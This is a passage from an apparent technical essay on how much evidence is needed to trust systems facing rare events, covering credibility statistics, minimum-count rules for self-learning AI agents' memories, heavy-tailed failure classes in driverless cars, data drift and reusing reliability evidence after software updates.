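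Suppose a system's true success rates on different kinds of obstruction average 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance between kinds is 0.0025 and the average variance of a single outcome is 0.0875, so k is 35. The next table shows the typical error, in percentage points, of three ways to estimate the success rate on one kind.

| Observations | Use the 90% average | Use the observed rate | Shrinkage |
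|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| 35 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The best cut-off for switching from the average to the observed rate is 35, the same as k. Shrinkage has a smaller error than this cut-off at every count, and the difference is largest at 35. If the standard deviation between kinds were 15 points instead of 5, k would be 3, so no single cut-off can suit every problem. Mahler (1986), in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, suggests that the full-credibility standard is about eight times k, so 1,082 claims would match a k of about 135.

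Shrinkage needs a suitable default, though. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) examined ten years of records from 96 US commercial motor insurers and found that pulling small insurers' estimates towards the overall average made most of them too high. The problem could be worse for flooded roads. With no observations, shrinkage gives a success rate of 90% for a flooded road, the same as for a traffic cone. Riley and colleagues quote the statistician Hans van Houwelingen's warning that shrinkage works on average but may fail in a particular problem.

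### What the count leaves out

A record can meet any minimum number of observations and still come from conditions unlike those it is used to predict. Many US pension plans recorded unusually high numbers of deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic, which made it easier to reach 1,082 deaths. Using those deaths without adjustment would have overstated future death rates and made pension debts look too small. The IRS's *Plan-Specific Substitute Mortality Tables for Determining Present Value* (2024) therefore adjusts the expected number of deaths for 2020 to 2022, raising it by 7.5% for 2022. Commenters had asked the IRS to exclude the pandemic years, but it refused because the latest remaining data could then be more than four years old and less reliable for predicting future death rates.

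The pension regulation also limits the age of the data and stops a plan from using its own table if the number of people covered changes by more than 20%, unless an actuary certifies that the table still predicts their deaths accurately. An operator counting crossings of flooded roads could set similar conditions, such as requiring crossings from at least ten storms and restarting the count after a change to the braking software. These conditions may matter more than whether the minimum is 30 or 40.

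### Waiting and the hot stove effect

Observations also take time, and waiting for them can do harm. If a new treatment would save one more patient in every hundred, a hospital that treats 1,000 patients a year loses ten lives for each year it waits. Laroche and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their simulations. SPIBB was too cautious with small data sets when the existing policy was poor and easy to improve on.

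A learner that acts on too few observations can also get stuck because bad early luck makes it avoid a good option. Jerker Denrell and James March described this problem in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Once the learner avoids the option, it never finds out that the option was better than it looked. Mistakes caused by good early luck are corrected because the learner keeps using the option and sees further results.

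Suppose a new option succeeds 70% of the time and the familiar one 60%. A learner who drops the new option if the first try fails will abandon the better choice 30% of the time. If the learner instead tries it ten times and drops it only if fewer than 60% of the tries succeed, the chance falls to 15%. With 50 tries, it falls to 5%. A minimum number of tries before giving up on an option therefore weakens the hot stove effect.

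Requiring a minimum number of observations before a system may try an option prevents it from collecting those observations. If an operator's cars must detour around every flooded road until they have made 2,995 successful crossings, they will never make any. The operator has to plan another source of evidence, such as a test track, or accept that the rule is a permanent ban.

### When a hard threshold still makes sense

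A threshold can be useful when a program searches many options for the best one. Suppose 20 new manoeuvres each succeed 70% of the time, while the existing one succeeds 90% of the time. If the program tries each new manoeuvre three times, it is almost certain (99.98%) that at least one will have a perfect record and look better than the existing one. With 20 tries each, the chance that any of them looks better falls to 14%. Shrinkage would also prevent most of these mistakes, but only with a reasonable default and k. A threshold is cruder but does not depend on those choices.

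When some options succeed or fail more clearly than others, a confidence bound is usually a better threshold than a fixed number of observations. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts a new policy only if a lower confidence bound shows that it improves on the existing policy. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, this method chose a worse policy at most 5% of the time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide how many candidate answers a language model should generate before choosing one. By this method, six successes in six planned trials are enough to show at 95% confidence that an option beats one with a 60% success rate.

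For rare failures, these approaches largely lead to the same rule. When a record contains no failures, its confidence bound depends only on the number of observations, so requiring a particular bound amounts to requiring a minimum number of observations. With shrinkage, using a default success rate of 90% and a k of 35, the estimated failure rate falls to 1 in 1,000 after 3,465 clean crossings, compared with 2,995 for the 95% confidence bound. A hard minimum is therefore a reasonable rule for permission to take a serious risk, provided that the observations are representative and a tolerable alternative exists in the meantime. An operator can also publish the minimum in advance, and an outsider can check it.

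Justifying a precaution may take far less evidence. Suppose again that crossing is acceptable only if it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A system at exactly that limit has less than a 5% chance of failing at all in its first 51 crossings. One failure in those 51 crossings is therefore enough to reject, at the 95% level, the claim that the system meets the limit. Supporting that claim at the same level requires 2,995 crossings without a failure.

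An unnecessary detour wastes only a few minutes, which adds to this asymmetry, so an operator may reasonably order detours on much weaker evidence than one failure. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant of SPIBB with a similar asymmetry. The variant can make a seldom-tried action less likely on little evidence, but can make it more likely only after the action has been tried a minimum number of times. Their proof of safety does not cover the variant, but it was safer than the original in most of their experiments and usually scored higher.

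A precaution can also cause harm. A car that brakes hard for every puddle may cause rear-end collisions, so that precaution should require more evidence. A precaution can also last too long, because cars that avoid floods collect no evidence that a software update has made them safe there. This is known as the hot stove effect. After one failure, the operator can take the precaution and start test-track runs at the same time, so that the evidence for lifting it can come from the track.

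## Do minimum counts help AI agents that learn from their own experience?

Some AI agents write new rules for themselves after every task, whereas the operator of a driverless fleet can take months over a rule about flooded roads. In these agents, a language model chooses an action, such as calling software or placing an order, receives the result and chooses again. After each attempt at a task, called an episode, the program prompts a language model, often the same one, to write a short lesson from the record of what happened. It saves the lesson as text and adds it to the model's instructions when a similar task comes up. The model's parameters stay fixed, so everything the agent has learned is in the saved text.

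A developer can require a minimum amount of evidence before the program stores a lesson, shows it to the model, or lets it change an action. If the program stores a lesson that hasn't yet met the minimum, it can keep adding evidence for it, but if it discards the lesson, it loses the evidence collected so far. There is only weak evidence so far that a minimum count improves the performance of agents that learn from their own experience.

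### One episode or two

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced EvoPathBench, a test in which agents trade in a simulated market. The market belongs to one of six families. In one, prices keep drifting in the same direction, and in another, they return to an underlying value. Each agent goes through five learning episodes in sequence. After each episode, the benchmark copies the agent's memory and tests the copy on separate episodes from which the agent can't learn.

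There are 1,800 streams of three kinds, each with five episodes. In the first kind, all the episodes come from one family. The second kind tests what the agent forgets, with two episodes from one family and then three from different families. In the third kind, the market follows one pattern for three episodes and the opposite pattern for the last two.

Two of the methods differ mainly in how much evidence they require. One creates or changes a rule after a single episode, while the other waits until two episodes have led the model to propose the same strategy for the same conditions. The scores below reflect trading returns, with penalties for breaking risk limits, relative to an agent that learns nothing.

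| Test | One episode required | Two episodes required |
|---|---|---|
| Similar new tasks | −0.460 | −0.036 |
| Less similar new tasks | −0.166 | 0.062 |
| Gain one update after the pattern reverses | 0.471 | −0.031 |
| Gain two updates after the pattern reverses | 0.716 | −0.180 |

The higher minimum may plausibly keep out bad rules and slow adaptation, but the data do not establish either effect. Lin and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and no method's gain after a reversal is statistically significant once they correct for the number of comparisons. In a separate check, they presented the same five episodes in three different orders. The two-episode memory's score ranged from 0.479 to 2.355, a spread more than four times the gap between the two memories on similar tasks. Averages over many streams should vary less, but it isn't clear how much less.

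The gain of 0.716 also depends on a low starting score. Before the single-episode memory had seen any evidence of the reversal, it scored 0.628 below the agent that learns nothing. Two updates later, it scored only 0.088 above that agent, so most of the gain was recovery from a deficit that its own earlier rules had probably caused.

The streams are also very short for a method that needs two episodes to adopt a rule. Only two episodes follow the reversal, so the method can't normally adopt a replacement rule until the stream is over, and then only if both episodes support the same strategy. It can drop an old rule sooner, because the model may mark a rule invalid without a second episode. A stream of 50 episodes might give a very different result.

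### Two episodes of what?

The two-episode memory counts how often the model proposes a strategy, whether or not the strategy made money. The complete memories that Lin and colleagues publish for one stream show how this can go wrong. The single-episode memory contains a rule to sell part of a holding when the price is well above the asset's estimated value, and lists two profitable episodes as evidence. The agent's scores in those episodes match, to the last digit, those of another agent on the same stream whose sell orders all went unfilled, so the agent almost certainly sold nothing in either episode and profited by keeping the whole holding. One of the two episodes supporting the two-episode memory's version of this rule has the same problem.

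After the fifth episode, the single-episode memory replaced the selling rule with a rule to buy in a rising market. The two rules don't conflict, since the first applies when the estimated value is falling and the second when it is rising. But the program stores only one rule for each market description, and both rules fell under the same broad description. Narrower descriptions would have preserved both rules, though evidence for each would then accumulate more slowly.

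### Lessons that occurred only once

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM has built into its products. The researchers tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as email and payments. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 practice episodes produced 290 lessons. The system merged near-duplicates, leaving 191 guidelines, and recorded each guideline's support, which is the number of lessons behind it. 144 guidelines had a support of one. The agent then attempted 168 new tasks.

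| Guidelines given to DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 134 (79.8%) |
| A 12-point summary | 139 (82.7%) |
| The 47 with support of two or more | 144 (85.7%) |
| All 191 | 150 (89.3%) |

A minimum of two would have removed three quarters of the guidelines and lost six of the 16 extra tasks. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that most of the value lies in lessons about particular situations that came up only once. Six tasks is weak evidence for this, given their own estimates of noise. About 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure across identical runs, and they treat any gap below about five tasks as noise. If each of those 32 tasks was equally likely to switch in either direction, two identical systems would differ by at least six tasks 38% of the time, and by at least 16 tasks less than 1% of the time. The guidelines as a whole therefore helped, but it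 is uncertain whether those with a support of one did.

A second experiment provides better evidence. It used IBM's own agent, CUGA, instead of AppWorld's standard one. The model GLM-5.3-Flash completed 87.8% of tasks without memory, 88.4% with the 29 guidelines that had a support of at least three, and 93.2% with all 164, so a minimum of three would have lost nearly all the benefit. Each figure is the average of two runs, and both runs with the full set scored higher than all the others.

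The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with a selection of its guidelines. It completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 guidelines, and 55.4% with about 29, chosen for high support or because they came from a task like the current one. The last two results differ by seven tasks, which is again close to the noise. If the difference is real, the model may handle long instructions poorly. Its rarer guidelines may also have been worse, since each model wrote its own.

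One guideline with high support was wrong. Many applications return a long list one page at a time, and the guideline was to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it took the first page of five items for the last and missed the rest. Engineers rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page is empty. Jayaram and colleagues stress that support measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct. They would not let such a memory run unattended without some check on correctness.

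### What counts as an independent observation

An agent can draw the same wrong lesson from several episodes because one model interprets them all and makes the same assumption each time. Ten such lessons may provide little more evidence than one, like ten flooded roads after a single storm.

The system in *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has much stricter counting rules. Each of its beliefs has the form "under condition C, action A has result Y". A belief may guide later actions only after at least two episodes with different objects support it, and at least one of these observations must not come from a decision that the belief influenced. In a household simulation, for example, a task with bread led the agent to believe that it can cool an object only while holding it at an open fridge. A task with lettuce confirmed this two tasks later, and the agent then used the belief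 to cool a mug.

EvoBelief counts all the measurements from one experiment as a single test. A result that every rival explanation predicts supports none of them. If the agent did not bring about the condition being tested, or could not see the outcome, the test is inconclusive. If the trading benchmark had similarly required the agent to have carried out the strategy, it would have excluded the profits from sales that never happened. EvoBelief also compares predictions with what the environment returned, not with the model's summary, which gives some protection against repeated misreadings.

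An agent that uses several memories at once also has to work out which of them helped. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, rerun a task several times, leaving out a different memory each time. If the agent succeeds with or without a memory, its success is poor evidence that the memory is useful. In their experiments, this method worked better than testing each memory alone, because memories can help or interfere with one another.

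Wang and colleagues also tested whether requiring at least two supporting observations helped. In a grid puzzle with 240 episodes, the agent solved 69.6% with the requirement and 68.3% when it could act on a belief after one supporting observation. They report this three-episode difference as a null result. The puzzle is deterministic, so the same action under the same conditions always has the same result, and one accurate observation is nearly enough. Where chance affects outcomes, two observations are far too few, because after two successes in two attempts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 78%. Wang and colleagues recommend statistical tests instead of counts for such settings.

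The ability to gather evidence mattered far more than the minimum. EvoBelief runs its own experiments in the puzzle, and without them its success rate fell from 79% to 0.4% because the crucial beliefs never gained independent support. Experiments also helped it adapt when, after 20 episodes, the key that opens the door changed without notice. In one stream, the agent dropped its old belief after failures in episodes 21 and 22 and had confirmed the new one by episode 26. A minimum of two observations need not make an agent slow to adapt if it can seek the second one itself.

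### From two confirmations to 95.5%

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Compiled Memory*, use a formula in place of a count. A new fact starts with a confidence of 0.5. Each confirmation removes 70% of the remaining doubt, so a confidence of c becomes

1 − 0.3(1 − c),

and each contradiction multiplies c by 0.7. The program writes facts into the agent's permanent instructions at a confidence of about 0.85, so one or two confirmations are enough. The next table compares the formula with the rule of succession, which starts from a uniform prior.

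| Confirmations | Formula | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 85% | 67% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9997% | 92% |

The rule of succession needs 21 confirmations to reach 95.5%. A faster rise could be reasonable if nearly all new facts were true, and Rhodes and Kang have a language model screen them first. But their formula gives every confirmation the same weight, whether or not it is independent of the others. It also discounts earlier observations very quickly. Two confirmations in a row raise confidence in any fact to at least 91%, even after a hundred contradictions. A contradiction followed by two confirmations gives 94%, while the same three observations with the contradiction last give 67%.

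The resulting instructions raised GPT-4o's score on a test of finding clauses in contracts from 61.9% to 70.5%. This gain is evidence that the selected facts are useful as a whole, but the confidence figure is better read as a way to rank facts than as the probability that a fact is true.

Xu and colleagues set no minimum count. They represent a memory's usefulness by a Beta distribution, which distinguishes one success in one trial from 97 in 100. The program draws a random value from each memory's distribution and uses the memories with the highest values. If the distributions came from those counts and a uniform prior, the memory with one success would get a higher value than the one with 97 about 8% of the time, so it would occasionally be tried. This is sensible for exam questions, where a bad memory leads to only one wrong answer. But a neural network estimates the distributions from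 the text of the task and the memory, so, as with evidential deep learning, their width doesn't reliably show how many trials took place.

### Testing a rule before storing it

An agent can also collect evidence deliberately before it stores a rule. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the agent adopts a rule temporarily and tries it on 8 tasks where the rule should help, 16 designed to reveal where it doesn't apply, and 16 that the agent can already solve. The agent stores the rule only if it helps on the first group, fails on at most 5% of the second and does almost no damage on the third.

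In one run, 104 of 380 candidate rules passed. Another 101 helped enough on the first group but did not pass, and they failed on an average of 23% of the second group. When Tang and colleagues removed the second group, the share of stored rules that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. This result supports searching for counterexamples much more strongly than any of these studies supports waiting until a lesson recurs.

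Sixteen tests are still few. One failure would be a 6% failure rate, which is too high, so a rule has to pass all 16. Even then, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 17%, and a rule that fails one time in ten has a 19% chance of passing all 16. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version, which requires the upper bound itself to be below 5%. At 95% confidence, that takes at least 59 tests without a failure.

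Testing can also block useful changes, because checks on old tasks can keep outdated rules in place. In one EvoPathBench stream, after the market had changed, a set of candidate instructions raised the score on the new task by 12.1 but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9, and the program rejected it. More generally, Lin and colleagues found that acceptance checks cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The checks agreed with later performance only about 56% of the time, with or without the stricter rule, and they prevented harm mainly by letting fewer updates through.

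### Keeping a severe event that happened once

A minimum of two means that an agent must face a rare danger a second time without the lesson from the first. If roads flood every 100 days on average, the agent would not use the lesson from a disastrous first crossing until after the second flood, about 100 days later. None of these evidence requirements depends on how bad the outcome was. The simplest memory in EvoPathBench retrieves the highest-scoring record that matches the situation, so it would retrieve a lesson from any matching success ahead of one from a disaster.

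IBM's system comes closest to a good arrangement. Its support thresholds affect which guidelines the model is given but never delete any, and a guideline with a support of one can still be included if it came from a similar task. Jayaram and colleagues describe an assistant that called the submission tool twice for one expense claim because it had not first converted the receipt to an accepted format. With the lesson from that one episode, it converted another employee's receipt first and submitted the claim once. Following the lesson took almost no extra work, while a repeated submission could cause a duplicate payment.

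Similarity is too unreliable for retrieving records of more serious events. A safer design would keep the full record of the event, protect it from merging and deletion, and apply a narrow precaution, such as asking a person to confirm, whenever the agent is about to repeat the action. As with flooded roads, one event is enough to justify a precaution. Wang and colleagues say that costly or irreversible experiments would need explicit risk limits or human approval.

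The program should also not treat a safe outcome as a contradiction of the warning. Suppose an action causes serious harm one time in 100. There is a 90% chance that the next ten attempts will all be safe. If the program counted each safe attempt as a contradiction, the formula in *Compiled Memory* would lower the warning's confidence from 85% to 2%. A record of one failure in 11 attempts would preserve the evidence. If the tolerable failure rate is 1 in 1,000, that record is still strong evidence that the action is too dangerous. Unless engineers had fixed the cause, it would take about 4,700 further attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is tolerable.

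## What changes over a long operating life?

A requirement such as 4,700 further attempts without a failure assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same throughout. Over several years, they rarely do. New kinds of events occur, conditions drift, developers retrain their models on recent data, and updates replace the software that produced the earlier results. Ten years of operation can therefore provide much less than ten times the evidence of one year.

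### Fixing failures one at a time

Developers usually improve a system in service by fixing each failure after it occurs. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this may barely reduce the risk. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two driverless cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first car's surprises come from 100 kinds of event, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion test miles, its developer has seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, has fixed them all. The second car's surprises come from 100,000 kinds of event, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After a billion test miles, its developer has seen only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

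If there are N kinds of event, each with rate λ, and developers permanently fix each kind the first time it appears, the expected failure rate after exposure t is

Nλe^(−λt).

In the running example of 1,000 cases a day, suppose rare classes together make up 1% of cases and the system fails on each rare class until someone fixes that failure.

| | 1,000 classes, each 1 in 100,000 | 1 million classes, each 1 in 100 million |
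|---|---|---|
| Failures a day at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Failures a day after 1 year | 0.26 | 9.96 |
| Failures a day after 10 years | practically zero | 9.6 |
| Classes fixed in 10 years | 1,000 | about 36,000 |

With a million classes, the developers would make about ten fixes a day for ten years and remove only 4% of the failures.

Koopman's slides have a question mark after the claim that real roads have such a heavy tail of rare events. An operator can test the claim with the Good-Turing estimate of the share of cases that come from unseen classes. After a year, that share would be about 0.03% with a thousand classes, but still about 1% with a million.

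*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes a worst-case bound by Bishop that requires the number of faults but not their rates. A fault with rate λ stays hidden during exposure t with probability e^(−λt), so on average it still contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate. This contribution is largest when λ is 1/t, which gives a limit of N/(et) for N faults, where e is about 2.718. For 100 faults and a billion miles, the limit is one failure in 27 million miles. With 100,000 faults, lowering the limit to one failure in 100 million miles would take 3.7 trillion miles, more than all the driving in the United States in a year.

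These calculations assume that each fix repairs only one class. If each fix also repaired 99 related classes, failures in the system with a million classes would fall from 10 a day to 0.26 a day in ten years. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situation will help. How fast risk falls therefore depends at least as much on how widely each fix applies as on how many miles the fleet drives.

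Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, also warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that ruling this out by road testing alone would mean restarting the count of miles after every fix. They add that many cars can encounter the same kind of unusual event at once, such as pedestrians in costume at Halloween, so a fault may cause many accidents before anyone can repair it.

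Retraining may also fail to correct a known problem. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one network handles most of the steps from camera image to driving decision, makes unwanted behavior hard to remove. Waymo's cars also resumed entering closed freeway lanes months after a recall meant to prevent it.

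### How quickly a record ages

Even when no new classes appear, old data can stop representing current conditions well. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and the performance gap between them widened over time. The study's other tests used news articles, academic papers, satellite images and several decades of school yearbook photographs.

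Hospitals have the same problem because patients, treatments and record-keeping all change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of five models that predict the risks of heart surgery. The study used UK records from 2012 to 2019 and found strong evidence that the models' performance declined. It attributed the decline to changes in the data and in which variables mattered most.

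*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measured the decline for models trained on records from one US health system, MGB, and tested on records from another, Duke. After two years, a model trained only on the most recent year's records performed 11.5% worse than it had on Duke data from its training year. The paper's own method, ADAPT, performed 2.64% worse. The most influential features in ADAPT's predictions kept similar weights from year to year, which suggests that it relied on lasting patterns.

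A third method, maximin, is designed for the least favourable mix of data. Its performance declined by only 1.77% over eight years, but when new it had the poorest worst-case score of the methods, 0.731 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Slow decline is therefore not enough to recommend a model.

All these figures are averages over many patients or documents, so they could hide a much faster decline on a rare condition.

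An operator can allow for ageing by giving old observations less weight. Suppose an observation loses half its weight every year. At 1,000 cases a day, the record is then never worth more than 365,000/ln 2, or about 527,000, fresh cases, however long the operator collects them. About five of those would be flooded roads. If the system handles five flooded roads without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate on such roads is 45%, compared with 8% after 36 flooded roads. The right half-life depends on the subject, since road layouts change much faster than the physics of water and brakes.

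### How long a change can stay hidden

The operator might prefer to give old data full weight until there is evidence of a change. For a rare class, that evidence can take years to arrive. Suppose the frequency of flooded roads doubles from 3.65 a year to 7.3, and the operator knows the old rate exactly. A reasonable alarm would go off at eight or more flooded roads in a year, which happens in only 3% of years at the old rate. But after the doubling, the alarm has only a 45% chance of going off in a given year.

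To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level, the operator needs about two and a half years of data. In that time the cars would meet about 18 flooded roads instead of nine. If the operator has to estimate the old rate from five years of records, detection takes roughly six years. If floods come in batches of ten and the number of storms doubles, detection takes 25 years even when the old rate is known. For comparison, if a class goes from ten cases a day to twenty, the operator has an 84% chance of detecting the change within a day.

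Rainfall records might reveal the extra floods much sooner, but they would not show a change in how the cars handle floods. If an ageing sensor raised the failure rate on flooded roads from 1% to 10%, the operator would wait 2.7 years on average for the first failure, because the cars meet only 3.65 floods a year. An operator therefore can't rely on the fleet's record to show when the evidence about a rare class has gone out of date.

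### What a data window forgets

Many developers deal with change by keeping only recent data. A 90-day window holds 90,000 cases, with 0.9 flooded roads on average, so it has a 41% chance (e^(−0.9)) of containing none. Over ten years, about 15 of the 36 flooded roads would appear when the window held no earlier example. A 300-day window lowers the chance of containing no example to 5%, but it also keeps ordinary cases for longer than the operator may want.

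The window can differ by class. The operator could keep ordinary cases for 90 days and the latest 20 flooded-road cases regardless of age, which would mean going back about five and a half years.

A neural network can lose an ability it learned well from earlier data. In *Temporal Generalization*, training at each stage starts from the previous stage's parameters and uses data from the new period. This procedure does not protect what the network learned about cases missing from the new data. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting.

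Retraining can change how a model responds to a rare event even when the new data contain no examples of it. Suppose a model sets the braking force for a fleet of cars by adding 0.5 for a wet surface and 0.5 for standing water, so a car brakes at half force on a wet road and at full force on a flooded one. The fleet then gets better tyres and no longer needs to brake on wet roads. If the recent data include wet roads but no floods, retraining lowers the first parameter to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5. The cars then brake at only half force on a flooded road.

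Developers can reduce this loss through replay, mixing stored examples of old cases into the new training data. In the braking model, a few stored flood examples would produce a large error after the first number fell, and training would raise the second number to 1.

Replay also has drawbacks. Floods stored at their natural frequency of 1 in 100,000 would hardly influence the training of a large network, so developers have to include them more often. If floods make up 1% of the training data, a model that learns to recognise them will overestimate their odds about a thousandfold unless someone corrects its scores. Old examples can also teach outdated answers. After a switch to lower cars, for instance, developers would have to relabel every flooded road in the stored data that the old cars could cross but the new ones could not.

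### When prevention removes the evidence

A successful precaution can make the danger it prevents look smaller than it is. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of sudden deterioration without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and only 10 deteriorate, so the recorded rate is 10%. A model retrained on these records would give similar patients a 10% risk. If staff then stopped treating them, 40 in every 100 would deteriorate.

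The hospital needs to know what would have happened without treatment, and its records don't contain that outcome. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem for a safety monitor that can override a driverless car's planned movement. If the monitor lets the plan go ahead, later sensor data usually show whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. An engineer then has to simulate what the car and other road users would have done, using data from before the braking. Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the simulation model, and their calculations leave out the resulting uncertainty.

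In a simulator, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a precaution. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, let a simulated car drive without a monitor until it crashed, then replayed the same drive with emergency braking available for the last two seconds. This shows which crashes the monitor prevents. On real roads, an operator could learn some of what happens without the precaution by withholding it in a small random share of cases, but this is acceptable only where a failure does little harm. For serious dangers, the operator should at least record every intervention and exclude those cases from any count of situations that proved harmless.

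### What survives a software update

Engineers often describe a system with a long, successful record as "proven in use". IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, sets strict conditions for using such a record as evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the record must come from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Koopman, Kane and Black take a similar view of road tests, and generally do not count miles driven before the last change that could affect safety.

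The rule is statistically sound, because cases from an old version are not a sample of how the new one behaves. But it leaves very little evidence about each version of software that changes often. If the operator updates the system every three months, each version handles about 91,000 cases. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then no lower than about 1 in 30,000, and each version encounters fewer than one flooded road on average.

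Salako and colleagues think the rule may be too strict. Small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat weaker, evidence. Zhao and colleagues treat a thorough retraining or a move to another country as creating a new failure rate. For smaller changes, they accept a constant rate as a first approximation, arguing that a safety subsystem without machine learning might keep the car's overall failure rate stable while the learned parts change.

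Conservative Bayesian inference can use an old operating record as partial evidence about a new situation. It takes the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, which here are a probability φ that the new situation is no worse than the old one and a probability θ that each situation meets an engineering goal ε. In a driving example from Salako and colleagues, φ is 95%, θ is 90%, and a company wants to be 95% confident that its car has no more fatal accidents than human drivers in a new city. With no earlier record, the car must drive 75.5 million miles there without a death. By their formula, 460 million miles without a death in another city reduce this to about 17 million.

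### When a better record lowers confidence

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the method to a car that goes from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the winter mix and 9% of the summer mix, and they use these figures to justify a φ of 90%. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to claim a summer failure rate of at most p = 1 in 1,000. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 in summer, and that the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

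With a much longer winter record, however, the benefit disappears. Before any summer driving, and after n winter scenarios without a failure, the formula from Salako and colleagues gives a confidence of

(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ / [(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ) + (φ − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

if the assessor does not rule out a perfect car.

| Clean winter scenarios | Confidence in the summer claim |
|---|---|
| 0 (prior belief) | 80% |
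| 1 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 72% |
| 50,000 | 4.5% |

The decline comes from 1 − φ, the 10% probability that summer is worse than winter. The least favourable prior assigns all of it to a car that never fails in winter and fails slightly too often in summer. Such a car would always have a clean winter record, so this possibility becomes more probable as the record grows. An assessor who has stated only φ and θ has not ruled it out, although Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody would believe it.

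Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the problem by making the stronger assumption that the new version is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old version's failure rate. This is reasonable if, for example, engineers add an independent monitor that can only prevent failures, and the remaining doubt is about mistakes in their analysis. It is harder to justify if a different team writes a replacement from scratch using better methods. Those methods may produce better software in 90% of projects, but an exceptionally good old version would be hard to match.

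Under the stronger assumption, confidence rises steadily with the old record but can't exceed φ until the new version has a record of its own. With the same figures as before, an assessor without any old record needs 1,731 clean cases from the new version to be 95% confident. An unlimited clean record from the old version reduces this to 830, so the old record can replace at most about 900 new cases.

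Even if an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, they cannot assess it as if it were the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one gives optimistic predictions. Suppose the old software was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000 cases. After 5,000 cases without a failure, the probability that the next one fails would be about 1 in 150,000. Now suppose the new software is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 2,000 cases. It is at least as good in both situations, but after 5,000 cases without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is higher, about 1 in 26,000, because the rarer failures are much more likely not to appear during the test.

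### Is the new version really no worse?

An improvement to one part of a system can make the whole less safe. Terrosi and colleagues found that a round of further training could make the simulated car's driving software safer but the car less safe, because the remaining dangerous situations were increasingly of kinds that the car's monitor could not handle. Suppose the old software would cause 100 crashes in some distance and the monitor prevents 95 of them. If the new software would cause only 40 but the monitor prevents just 32, the number of crashes rises from five to eight.

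An assessor can base φ on the share of earlier updates that proved harmless, but confirming that they were harmless can take years for rare classes. Waymo's September 2025 release made its cars worse at waiting for school buses while their overall crash record stayed good, so a history based on crash rates could count that release as harmless. The assessor should therefore check whether an update is no worse for each important class, not only on average.

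Some evidence remains valid after a software update. New software doesn't change how often roads flood, so the operator can keep using its full record of flood frequency as long as the climate and routes stay the same. The recordings of 36 flooded roads also keep much of their value, because developers can test the new version on them before deploying it.

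## Can rare failures be measured without waiting for them?

Testing new software on 36 recorded floods takes far less time than waiting ten years for 36 new ones. Developers can also make failures more common in a test and correct for the higher rate afterwards, but this works only if the test includes every important kind of failure. They can extrapolate from the worst results of a small test, provided those results follow a regular pattern, or replay realistic use before release, provided future use resembles past use.

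### Sampling failures more often

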